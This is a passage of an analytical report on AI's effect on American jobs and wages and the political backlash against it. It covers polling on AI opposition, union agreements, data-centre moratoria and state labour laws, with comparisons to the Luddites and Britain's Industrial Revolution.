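The second measure is higher partly because it counts some of self-employed people's earnings as pay. A fall from 63.9% to 52.8% means hourly pay, adjusted for the prices of what businesses sell, is about 17% lower than if it had kept up with output per hour since 2000. Allen's original estimate for Britain shows a fall of about the same size, but Crafts disputes it. So the United States may fit Allen's description of the pause better than Britain did.

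### How much of this is AI?

The decline in the labour share began more than twenty years before ChatGPT. *The American Economy Is Growing, But Workers Are Getting A Shrinking Slice* (Hyatt, 2026) lists some of the explanations researchers have offered, including weaker unions, the rise of China and technological change, which includes machines that predate ChatGPT. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, MIT's summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research, attributes lower real wages among affected workers to automation since 1980.

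By a rough calculation, displacement by AI could have lowered labour's share by about 0.6 points. The share has fallen by 11 points since 2000. The calculation assumes that AI caused the whole gap in the ADP data, that nobody affected found other work, and that all of them would have earned average pay. It also assumes that the same was true of the whole economy and that output did not change. It leaves out any effect of AI on the pay of people who kept their jobs, but the ADP data suggest that this has been small.

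AI could also be lowering the labour share without displacing anyone. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose 9% in the second quarter of 2026, and companies that sell chips and computing power presumably earned some of that increase.

AI has not had much visible effect on productivity either. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) calls the evidence of gains "debatable and not large", although he thinks a small increase has begun. Furman, a former White House economic adviser to Barack Obama, told Yicai that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Output per hour has grown an average of 2.1% a year since then, or about 14% altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think that the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes older than generative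 AI. Gregory Daco, the chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, also dates the gains to before AI, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*.

The pickup in productivity may even owe little to technology of any kind. Total factor productivity is the part of growth that remains after allowing for extra labour and equipment. A version that also allows for how hard firms are working their staff and machines grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

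Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the payroll study, is more optimistic. In February 2026 he argued that productivity was taking off as firms entered a "harvest phase" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). His argument rests on a "J-curve", in which a new technology lowers productivity while firms learn to use it and raises it later. Furman partly agrees. He thinks perhaps 10% of firms already get large gains from AI, most have hardly started, and some are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use it. If so, today's figures understate what AI will do to output, and possibly to jobs.

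For now, building AI seems to be creating more work than using AI has destroyed. Furman ran the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the data-centre boom and the rise in share prices that came with it. In the model, the two together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. A stock-market crash could reverse much of that, but the job losses in the slump would not be caused by AI replacing workers.

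### Would a wage lag last as long as Britain's?

Other work is easier to find now than it was for the weavers, which makes a long lag less likely. Young Americans, for example, have found more work in occupations less exposed to AI, though not quite enough to make up for the exposed jobs they lost. Hiring and firing have both slowed across the economy, which is bad for anyone looking for a first job.

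Unemployment insurance should also help a little. Economists generally expect such benefits to hold up pay because people can turn down the worst offers, whereas parish relief in southern England often held pay down by subsidising low wages. But American benefits usually last six months at most, and graduates who haven't found a first job generally can't claim them because they haven't lost one.

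AI can do a much wider range of tasks than the power loom, which makes a long lag more likely. Even in 1851, the industries that machines had changed most employed only a small part of the British workforce. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimate that AI may affect as many as 40% of all jobs, Knowable Magazine reports. When weavers moved into framework knitting, they pushed down pay there, and displaced office workers could push down one another's pay in many occupations at once. But AI can affect a job without replacing the worker. Mihov points out that hospitals want more radiologists than before, even though AI can now read medical scans, because each radiologist can handle far more images.

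The effect of adoption speed is less clear. The power loom took decades to replace hand weaving, which remained just viable enough for people to stay in it. By 2025, nearly half of American workers were using AI. Faster adoption could make pay fall more sharply but shorten the decline, because people would have less reason to stay in a dying trade. But widespread use does not mean that firms have reorganised around AI, and Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) note in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that with technologies of this kind, better capabilities usually come first, then investment and adoption, and only then measurable effects on productivity and jobs.

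The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*. That is 3.63% of American GDP a year, a larger share than the railway boom took. By Allen's reasoning, needing so much capital makes wages more likely to lag. But American firms can raise money and buy equipment worldwide, so investment may catch up with the technology faster than it did in Britain. However, Furman expects the extra demand to keep interest rates higher, which discourages house-building. Expensive housing could then limit what wages buy, as expensive bread did in Britain.

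The length of any lag probably depends most on whether AI can also do the new tasks it creates, since Acemoglu and Johnson credit new tasks with the recovery of British wages. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Knowable Magazine that if AI could do any cognitive task, there might be few economic roles left that only people could fill, and wages could then fall far unless governments intervened. People might still have work where customers want a human, such as childcare or psychotherapy, but those jobs would have to absorb workers from nearly every other occupation.

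David Autor and Simon Johnson are more hopeful. They want AI to help people without medical or other advanced degrees do work that now requires an expert. In one study that Autor cites, clinicians with no experience of lung ultrasound obtained high-quality images with the help of an AI tool. Heating engineers already use AI to diagnose faults that once required a call to an expert. Both jobs still require someone on site. A junior analyst who works entirely on a screen has less protection, because an AI that helps with the analysis this year may be able to do all of it next year.

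## Who opposes AI, and how much of the opposition is about jobs?

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, and most expect it to reduce the number of jobs. But many people who campaign against it are worried about other things, such as electricity bills, copyright, children or human extinction. Pollsters usually ask about these worries separately, which makes it hard to tell how much of the opposition is about jobs.

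### What the polls asked

From 24 to 28 September 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

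Quinnipiac University asked that month, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which add up to the widely quoted 73%. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk. That may be true, but it doesn't mean they think disaster is likely, because the question was about something that could "potentially" happen, and a person can be somewhat concerned about a very small risk. In the same survey (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

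Few people seem to want to abandon AI. In the Quinnipiac survey, 30% wanted to pause development until somebody could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and 47% wanted companies to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. In early 2026, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026).

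The answer options that a poll offers affect its results a good deal. Pew Research Center lets people say they are equally concerned and excited about AI in daily life, and in June 2026, 37% did so, while only 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac offered no middle option when it asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% said more good. Still, Roser compared five surveys of random samples and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

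Polls like these also don't show how much people care. When Blue Rose Research (2026) asked voters in January about 39 political issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

### Jobs in general and one's own job

Pollsters have asked about jobs in several ways and found widespread pessimism. The table combines results from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, by McClain and Park of Pew (2026), with polls by CBS News (2026), Fox News and Gallup. The Gallup figures come from Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

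| Poll | Period asked about | Expect fewer jobs | Expect more jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News (registered voters) | Next 5 years | 59% | 7% |
| Gallup, May 2026 | Next 10 years | Nearly 80% | 6% |
| Pew, June 2026 | Next 20 years | 71% | 5% |
| CBS News, May 2026 | Not specified | 65% | 18% |

People are much less worried about their own jobs. In the Fox News poll, 69% of employed voters were unconcerned about losing theirs within five years. Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that 70% expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% worried that their own jobs would become obsolete, according to Briefly's *30% of Americans worry that AI will make their jobs obsolete*. More people express concern when the question is broader. In a poll of about 2,500 working-class voters for Working Families Power, a progressive group, 62% were concerned that AI would affect them or people close to them, according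 to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*.

Pew's results by age help to separate worry about jobs from worry about AI in general.

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 | Same, 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Same, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
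| 65 and over | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

In 2026 the oldest group was the most concerned about AI but the least likely to expect job losses. Many of them have retired, so they must have other reasons for disliking it.

The changes since 2024 suggest the opposite. Adults under 30 had the largest increases in both pessimism about jobs and concern about AI overall, while people aged 50 to 64 had the smallest increase in pessimism about jobs and became less concerned overall. This fits the payroll evidence, in which the losses fell on young people in exposed occupations. But four age groups are too few to prove much, and young adults also tell Pew that AI will make creativity and human connection harder. Fear for jobs may explain why young people have recently turned against AI, but not most of the public's unease.

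### Electricity, copyright, children and extinction

The main worries people name about AI depend on the options the pollster offers. In Anthropic's survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, 64% cited job loss, 56% becoming mentally dependent on AI, and 52% misinformation, according to Coinlive. (People could evidently choose several, since the percentages add up to more than 100%.) Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* quotes voters in their own words, and job loss is a top concern among Republicans, Democrats and independents alike.

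A Politico poll gave a different ranking. The biggest concern was higher electricity costs for 29%, blackouts for 24% and job loss for 21%, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. The poll also asked about data centres, the computing sites that AI runs on, which may have prompted people to think about electricity.

Support for a local data centre drops sharply if it would raise bills. In the Politico poll, 37% would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if it added $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. Quinnipiac found much more opposition in March 2026, with 65% against an AI data centre in their community. Some of the difference may be because Quinnipiac's question mentioned AI.

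Wooldridge (2026), in *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, reports that residents blocked or stalled 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Besides electricity, he mentions the buildings' ugliness and their demand for water as objections. Data centres are as easy to find as threshing machines were. But threshing machines took work from the people who attacked them, whereas keeping a data centre out of a town does little to protect jobs there, because local employers can use AI that runs in another state.

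The copyright dispute over AI is partly about jobs. An illustrator may object that an AI company trained its model on her pictures without paying her, and also that the model now competes with her for commissions. Paying her for the pictures would settle only the first complaint.

Parents who campaign for children's safety have no such connection with work, and neither do people who fear extinction, such as the protesters who called for a pause in AI development outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 21 March 2026. *Get with the times* (Bowman, 2026), an article on the history of the word "Luddite", includes a photograph of them.

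One person can have several of these worries. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, said his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to wipe out humanity.

### Unions, writers and performers

Unions have the most direct reason to oppose AI over jobs, but they mostly want a say in how employers use it. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, launched its "workers first" programme on AI, calling for stronger bargaining rights, training and limits on harmful uses of AI at work.

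In 2023 the United Auto Workers tried to turn productivity gains into free time by demanding a 32-hour week at full pay from the big American carmakers, but it did not get one. Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts were more hostile to the machines themselves. They struck for three days in October 2024, partly over automated cargo handling, and won limits on it in January 2025.

Film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 over several issues, including AI. Their new contract lets studios use AI but bars them from forcing writers to use it or treating AI-generated text as a writer's work. Actors also went on strike that year and won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves.

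These agreements resemble what the Nottingham stocking knitters wanted in 1811, which was control over how hosiers used the frames. Like the Yorkshire croppers, the writers had a strong union and acted while they still had a trade to defend. But the writers could strike legally and sign a contract, so they had no need to break machines.

The Working Families Power poll suggests that many workers want similar things. Of those polled, 84% supported free training for displaced workers, 79% supported making companies share the gains from AI through better pay, benefits or shorter hours, and 69% supported a tax on large companies that replace workers. Pollsters working for a campaign group may choose questions that suit it, but training was also the most popular response in the survey experiment on AI and offshoring.

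Some unions have reasons to support the AI industry. Construction workers build the data centres, so a moratorium on building them would take work from these workers now to prevent losses that other people might suffer later.

### The attacks of April 2026

A few people have turned to violence. Their targets in April 2026 included an Indianapolis city councilman's house and the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Wilkins's *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis, Will the Public Explode* reports that a 20-year-old firebombed Altman's home. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* reports two attacks on Altman that month. Neither article gives job loss as a motive, so the attacks are not good evidence of a backlash over displacement.

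Wilkins also cites the political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who argues that AI creates conditions in which political violence has started before. He attributes the anger to decisions in which people had no say, such as data centres imposed on small towns and public money for technology companies. As executives hire more guards, he expects the danger to shift to researchers, power substations and local politicians who approved data centres. Something similar happened in Yorkshire in 1812, when Luddites failed to get into the guarded mill at Rawfolds and then shot another mill owner.

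Wilkins mentions workers who admit to sabotaging their employers' AI, which may be the nearest modern equivalent to machine-breaking. Those workers have at least some connection with the technology's effects on their jobs, unlike somebody who attacks a stranger's home.

### How American politicians have lined up

Soon after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, predicted that Democrats would be likelier than Republicans to campaign against AI over jobs. He gave four reasons:

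- Many Democrats already attack large corporations, and can accuse Republicans of siding with technology companies against workers.
- Republicans hold power and have publicly backed the AI boom. Turning against it would also anger their donors and supporters in the technology industry.
- AI threatens young, urban office workers most, and they tend to vote Democratic.
- Republicans can point to new manual jobs in building data centres and present AI as a trade of office work for blue-collar work.

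Opinion has moved in the direction Leicht predicted. The table uses figures from Roser; Labow; Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*; YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026); and da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*, which reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll.

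| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| More concerned than excited, June 2026 | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Concerned about AI's threat to jobs | 61% | 47% | 14 |
| AI is developing too fast, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI's risks are very serious, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Democrats and Republicans differ more on the speed and risks of AI than on jobs, although differences in wording make the comparison rough. The threat to jobs is therefore probably not the only reason Democrats are more worried. The share of liberals concerned that AI will end humanity has also risen since 2023, from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives has barely moved, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Democrats may be reacting to Trump's support for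 AI companies as much as to the threat to their jobs.

Democratic politicians combine these concerns. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen wants to "pump the brakes" until safeguards and testing are mandatory. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national data-centre moratorium to protect workers, consumers and the environment. Other Democrats have proposed taxing AI to pay for jobs programmes.

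Some of the strongest warnings about jobs have come from the right. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told Axios in May 2025 that AI would wipe out entry-level office jobs for people under 30. That October he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything. The same month, Sanders released a staff report estimating that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, a figure his staff produced with help from ChatGPT. Wooldridge finds Sanders and the Republican senator Josh Hawley often interchangeable on AI, although left and right still fight over immigration.

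Trump opposes slowing AI down, but 54% of Republicans think it is developing too fast, which gives Bannon and Hawley an audience in their own party. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

Leicht warns that fear for jobs may not produce support for strict regulation, because politicians can promise retraining or new construction work instead. Leicht also thinks anxiety about job losses usually matters more in politics than the losses themselves, which would help explain why politicians have taken up the issue so early.

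### Britain and the rest of the world

Americans are unusually negative about AI. Gallup found that more people had positive than negative feelings about it in 34 of the 37 countries it polled (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026). Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America tended to be excited about AI products, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous, though many people felt both excited and nervous. Poorer countries have fewer office jobs for AI to take, which may explain part of the regional difference.

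Britain is closer to the United States. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that AI products made 62% of Britons nervous and excited only 29%. Ipsos' averages across the 32 countries were 50% nervous and 51% excited.

British campaigners have mostly organised around issues other than jobs. In April 2026 LabourList, a website for supporters of the governing Labour Party, named three sources of anti-AI feeling: copyright, child safety and the environmental effects of data centres. In February 2025, more than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios to protest against a government plan to let AI companies train on their copyrighted work unless they opted out.

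The LabourList article argues that Britain depends too heavily on services and American technology investment to resist AI as some American politicians want to, and that Labour should redistribute the gains and protect workers from shocks. Wooldridge asks what Nigel Farage, the leader of the right-wing populist party Reform UK, would do if AI replaced immigration as voters' main worry, since Farage is supposed to be pro-business.

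### Did the opposition come before the job losses?

In the United States, concern about AI jumped before AI could have displaced many people. Pew found that 38% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The figure had reached 52% by the following summer and was still 52% in 2026. The Hollywood writers' strike began while concern was rising.

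Pessimism about jobs has risen more recently. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Some of the increase may reflect young people's trouble finding work in occupations exposed to AI, but the payroll data suggest that AI had affected few jobs.

Most of the British protests came after workers had begun to lose pay or work. The main exceptions were the attacks on the first spinning jennies and the 1812 attacks on power looms, which came before either machine had displaced many people.

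The early British protesters mostly feared for their own trades. By contrast, many Americans who dislike AI are retired or feel secure in their jobs, and the campaigners who have stopped data centres were often trying to keep their electricity bills down. Nobody polled the British public in 1800, so we can't know how many people disliked the new machines before being harmed by them. People whose trades were safe may also have disapproved, but they left no record unless they signed a petition or joined a crowd.

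## Could a backlash over jobs restrict or delay AI?

British machine-breakers delayed some machines for years but kept none out of the country for good. *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, predicts that opponents of AI will do no better. One of its examples is Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe who urged the Doge of Venice in the early 1470s to act against the printing press. He complained that cheap copies of Ovid were corrupting young girls and that printers were ruining writers like him, but the Doge took no notice.

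The argument about jobs runs as follows:

- More people gain from a labour-saving technology than lose by it. Most Britons in the 1810s were not skilled textile workers, and the machines promised them cheaper goods.
- The winners gain enough to ignore the losers. Legal AI will upset people studying to be lawyers, but most people will pay lower legal fees.
- Hardly any guild, union or group of workers has ever blocked a technology completely in the long run.

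The Luddites are a poor test of whether people who gain from a new technology will outvote those who lose from it, because hardly any workers could vote. The gains from industrialization were also slow to reach ordinary families.

The point about blocking technologies is much more convincing, but workers who can't stop a technology permanently can still win a useful delay. The Wiltshire shearmen may have kept finishing machines out of Trowbridge for about a dozen years. ChatGPT is only four years old, so even a much shorter delay would be a long time for AI.

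The article also concedes that AI threatens lawyers, doctors, accountants and writers, who make up a larger share of the population than ever before and have great influence over politics and the media. It accepts that the losses could be worse than in the Industrial Revolution and that new work might never make up for them. It ends by arguing that the more labour a technology saves, the more likely it is to meet serious barriers. So the prediction that a backlash will fail is strongest if AI changes work only modestly.

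### Votes, professions and permits

Today's office workers can help vote out a government, and other voters may join them. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (Free Systems, May 2026), the political economist Andrew Hall cites research showing that people judge the economy partly by how their neighbours and people like them are doing. An electrician whose daughter can't find a first job might vote against AI even if his own work is safe.

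Hall reports that when unemployment rises by one percentage point, the president's party tends to lose about one point of the vote. He guesses that a real backlash will start if unemployment rises by two points and the public clearly blames AI. From October's 4.1%, that would mean a rate of about 6%. Hall admits that his threshold is arbitrary. His voting estimates come mostly from times when jobs and output fell together, so they may not apply to a boom in which people lose their jobs.

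A strong union did not save the Yorkshire croppers once Parliament had repealed the laws that protected them. But the law still protects many professions by allowing only licensed people to do certain work. Such protection lasts longest where outside competition is weak, as it was for farmers who went back to threshing by hand. A defendant usually needs a locally licensed lawyer, while a company can buy translations or code from almost anywhere.

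AI companies also need enormous data centres, and local or state governments can refuse to let them build, so opponents can obstruct AI without persuading Congress.

However, restrictions have powerful opponents. Leicht argues that countries that hold back AI will lose out to those that don't, and that firms will find ways around the rules. He thinks both American parties have reasons to avoid plain limits on adoption, since Republicans want to keep their allies in the technology industry and Democrats don't want to look afraid of technology. Unions would support such limits, but he thinks AI threatens their members less than it threatens office workers.

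Companies can also use their money to stop a local government. According to the Texas Tribune, Hill County approved the first data-centre moratorium in Texas in May 2026, then withdrew it a month later after a developer sued for $100 million. Even if a local ban survived, employers in the area could still use AI software that runs in data centres elsewhere.

### The measures on offer

Politicians have proposed very different responses to AI and job losses, and some of them would not slow AI at all.

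| Measure | Example | Status | What it would slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium | New York's pause on very large sites | Began July 2026, for up to a year | New computing capacity in the state |
| Data-centre moratorium | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's federal bill | Introduced, unlikely to advance | New computing capacity nationwide |
| Human decision-maker | California's SB 947 | Signed September 2026 | Automated firing and discipline |
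| Layoff reporting | Connecticut's AI law | Reporting began October 2026 | Nothing directly |
| Limits on dismissal | Minnesota's 90-day paid transition | Proposed, not law in August 2026 | Each replacement, by about three months |
| Automation tax | Mississippi's HB 1810 | Made little progress in 2026 | Replacements that save little money |
| Compensation | New Jersey's extra unemployment benefits | Proposed, not law in August 2026 | Nothing directly |

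### Data-centre moratoria

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, Bernie Sanders's bill, is the most drastic of these. Nobody could start, continue or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws that:

- require the government to approve AI products before their release
- put policies in place to prevent AI from displacing workers, and share AI companies' wealth with the public
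- stop new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment
- let communities reject data centres, deny them subsidies and require them to create union jobs

Congress would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. If Congress read the condition about displacement strictly, the moratorium could last a long time, because no known policy would prevent all displacement.

Jobs are central to Sanders's case. Six of the ten warnings about AI's dangers in his bill concern machines replacing workers. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, but her own statement in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) was about surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. The Associated Press thought the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, according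 to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

States have gone further than Congress, but mostly for reasons other than jobs. On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium, pausing new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) gives the environment and the power grid as the reasons. Maine's legislature had approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the state's governor vetoed it. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict data centres. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026) reports that a stricter bill was on its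 way to Hochul by early December.

Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, also imposed a pause in August, stopping approvals for connecting data centres to the state's main grid until officials had audited the projects. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) reports that data centres accounted for about 90% of the 474 gigawatts of new power requests. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Oregon's governor asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, according to DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*.

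*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction. Some of these measures are mild. Memphis, for example, chose a short pause over a one-year moratorium (Building Design+Construction, *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium*, 2026).

The local bans have delayed very little so far. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, checked more than 300 of them project by project. Developers planned about 21 gigawatts of data centres in the areas covered, but SemiAnalysis expected delays to only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts. It expected 38 gigawatts to open nationwide in 2027. The Tom's Hardware article *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explains that most bans either did not cover a project's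 site, did not affect its permit or did not affect its timeline.

Those figures cover planned projects, so they may miss data centres that developers decided not to propose. They also leave out a separate pause by the Texas environmental regulator. Residents have other ways to stop a data centre, such as opposing its planning application, which may be why Wooldridge counts 48 projects blocked or stalled in 2025.

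Even an effective national moratorium on new data centres would leave existing ones running, so employers could keep replacing workers with the AI they already had. It would mainly slow the training of more capable systems and growth in the number of people who could use them, which makes it closer to a pause on development than a pause on deployment. Companies could respond by building abroad. Sanders's bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, but other countries could still use hardware they made themselves.

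### Keeping a human in charge

Unions have had more success with rules on how managers use AI. A law that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed on 30 September 2026 bars employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. If an automated system was the primary evaluator, a person must review and corroborate the decision, according to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours*. Workers have a right to know that the employer used AI and can ask to see the data behind the decision.

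Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025 because he thought it was too broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored several of the 2026 bills and declared victory when he signed them. Johnson (2026) broadly agreed in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*.

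The law would do little to stop AI from taking jobs. It limits the use of AI to manage workers, but a company could still replace 500 customer-service workers with AI as long as a manager made the decision. Hall collected three years of state bills on AI and found that most of those about labour dealt with monitoring workers and automated decisions about them, rather than mass displacement.

Another law in the same package does protect a job from AI. It bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI (California governor's office, 2026, *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections*). Worry about mistakes in court may have motivated the law as much as worry about lawyers' jobs did. Still, Transformer used lawyers as its example of a group whose complaints would have no effect. The rule could preserve some work for junior lawyers and keep some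 legal fees higher, though a lawyer who uses AI for research may still need fewer assistants.

Even if AI helps more people than it harms, those it harms may care more and organise better. A lawyer who might lose a career to legal AI has a strong reason to campaign against it, while a client who might save a few hundred dollars on a lawsuit is unlikely to campaign for it.

### Layoffs, taxes and compensation

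Laws that make employers report AI-related layoffs have attracted wide support. California's SB 951, which requires employers to disclose when AI caused a mass layoff, passed the state Assembly 56 to 15 (LegiScan's *CA SB951*). Connecticut employers must now tell the state whether a mass layoff relates to AI or another technological change (National Law Review's *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace AI* (2026)). In Congress, Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, want large employers, including the federal government's own agencies, to tell the Department of Labor when they lay people off because of AI (the Office of Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025)).

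New York's experience suggests that employers may not admit when AI contributes to layoffs. In March 2025 the state added a checkbox about AI to its mass-layoff form, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). By early 2026 more than 160 companies had filed notices covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none had named AI or automation as a cause, according to *New York Requires Companies to Disclose AI Role in Mass Layoffs*. Yet Challenger's figures suggest that employers across the country publicly blamed AI for roughly 55,000 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2025. Perhaps the AI-related cuts happened outside New York, but companies also have more reason to mention AI to investors than to a labour department.

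Reporting could speed up a backlash by giving the public an official number of job losses to blame on AI, or calm one if the number were small. It would not slow AI directly.

Proposals that would make it costlier to replace people have done worse. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*, from a firm that tracks state legislation, describes several:

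- Minnesota's bill would give workers who lose their jobs to AI 90 more days of employment on full wages, with access to retraining.
- New Jersey's would require 90 days' notice before an employer laid off 25 or more people because of AI, with penalties of up to $3,000 per worker. It would also give a tax credit of up to $750,000 to companies that adopt AI but keep their headcount.
- Mississippi's would have taxed employers with more than 50 staff up to $10,000 for each job they replaced with AI. New York considered a similar tax.

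These sums are small compared with a salary. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year. Keeping that worker for 90 days costs about $15,000, so a New Jersey employer who faced no other penalty would save money by breaking the rule and paying the $3,000. Mississippi's tax would equal two months' pay. It might protect a job that AI could do only slightly more cheaply, but not one where AI would save most of the salary every year.

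Measures tied to layoffs also don't apply when a company stops hiring young people for AI-exposed jobs. A tax on lost positions might cover some of these cases, but officials would have to determine why a company had not filled a job.

New Jersey's bill would also give people displaced by AI another 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. Such help might even speed up adoption by making workers less likely to resist, though Gingrich found that compensation did little to soften the political reaction to earlier automation. In Congress, the six bills on AI and jobs introduced in the year to March 2026 mostly concerned better data and training, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*.

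### What politicians talk about

American state bills could give a misleading picture of politics elsewhere. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers 1,514,950 speeches in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Chueri and Törnberg searched for terms related to AI and automation in many languages, then used Google's Gemini model to pick out speeches that connected AI with work. Gemini identified 5,317, and its relevance labels matched a human coder's for 98% of a sample of 538 speeches.

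The model then recorded whether each speaker presented AI's effect on work as a threat or an opportunity, and what the speaker wanted politicians to do. A speech could count towards two of these political responses.

| Response | Share of all responses mentioned | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Support for companies, infrastructure, national AI strategies |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Rights for workers, limits on surveillance, moratoria, robot taxes |
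| Training | 20.6% | Retraining, lifelong learning |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income |

Politicians were therefore more than twice as likely to propose supporting AI as restraining it. Safeguards against displacement made up only 27% of the "regulation and restriction" responses, or about 6% of all the responses mentioned. Copyright and the protection of creative and media industries made up a larger share of that category, at 36%.

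Politicians also rarely discussed AI and work. Chueri and Törnberg's figures imply that speeches on the subject rose from about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to 0.6% in early 2026.

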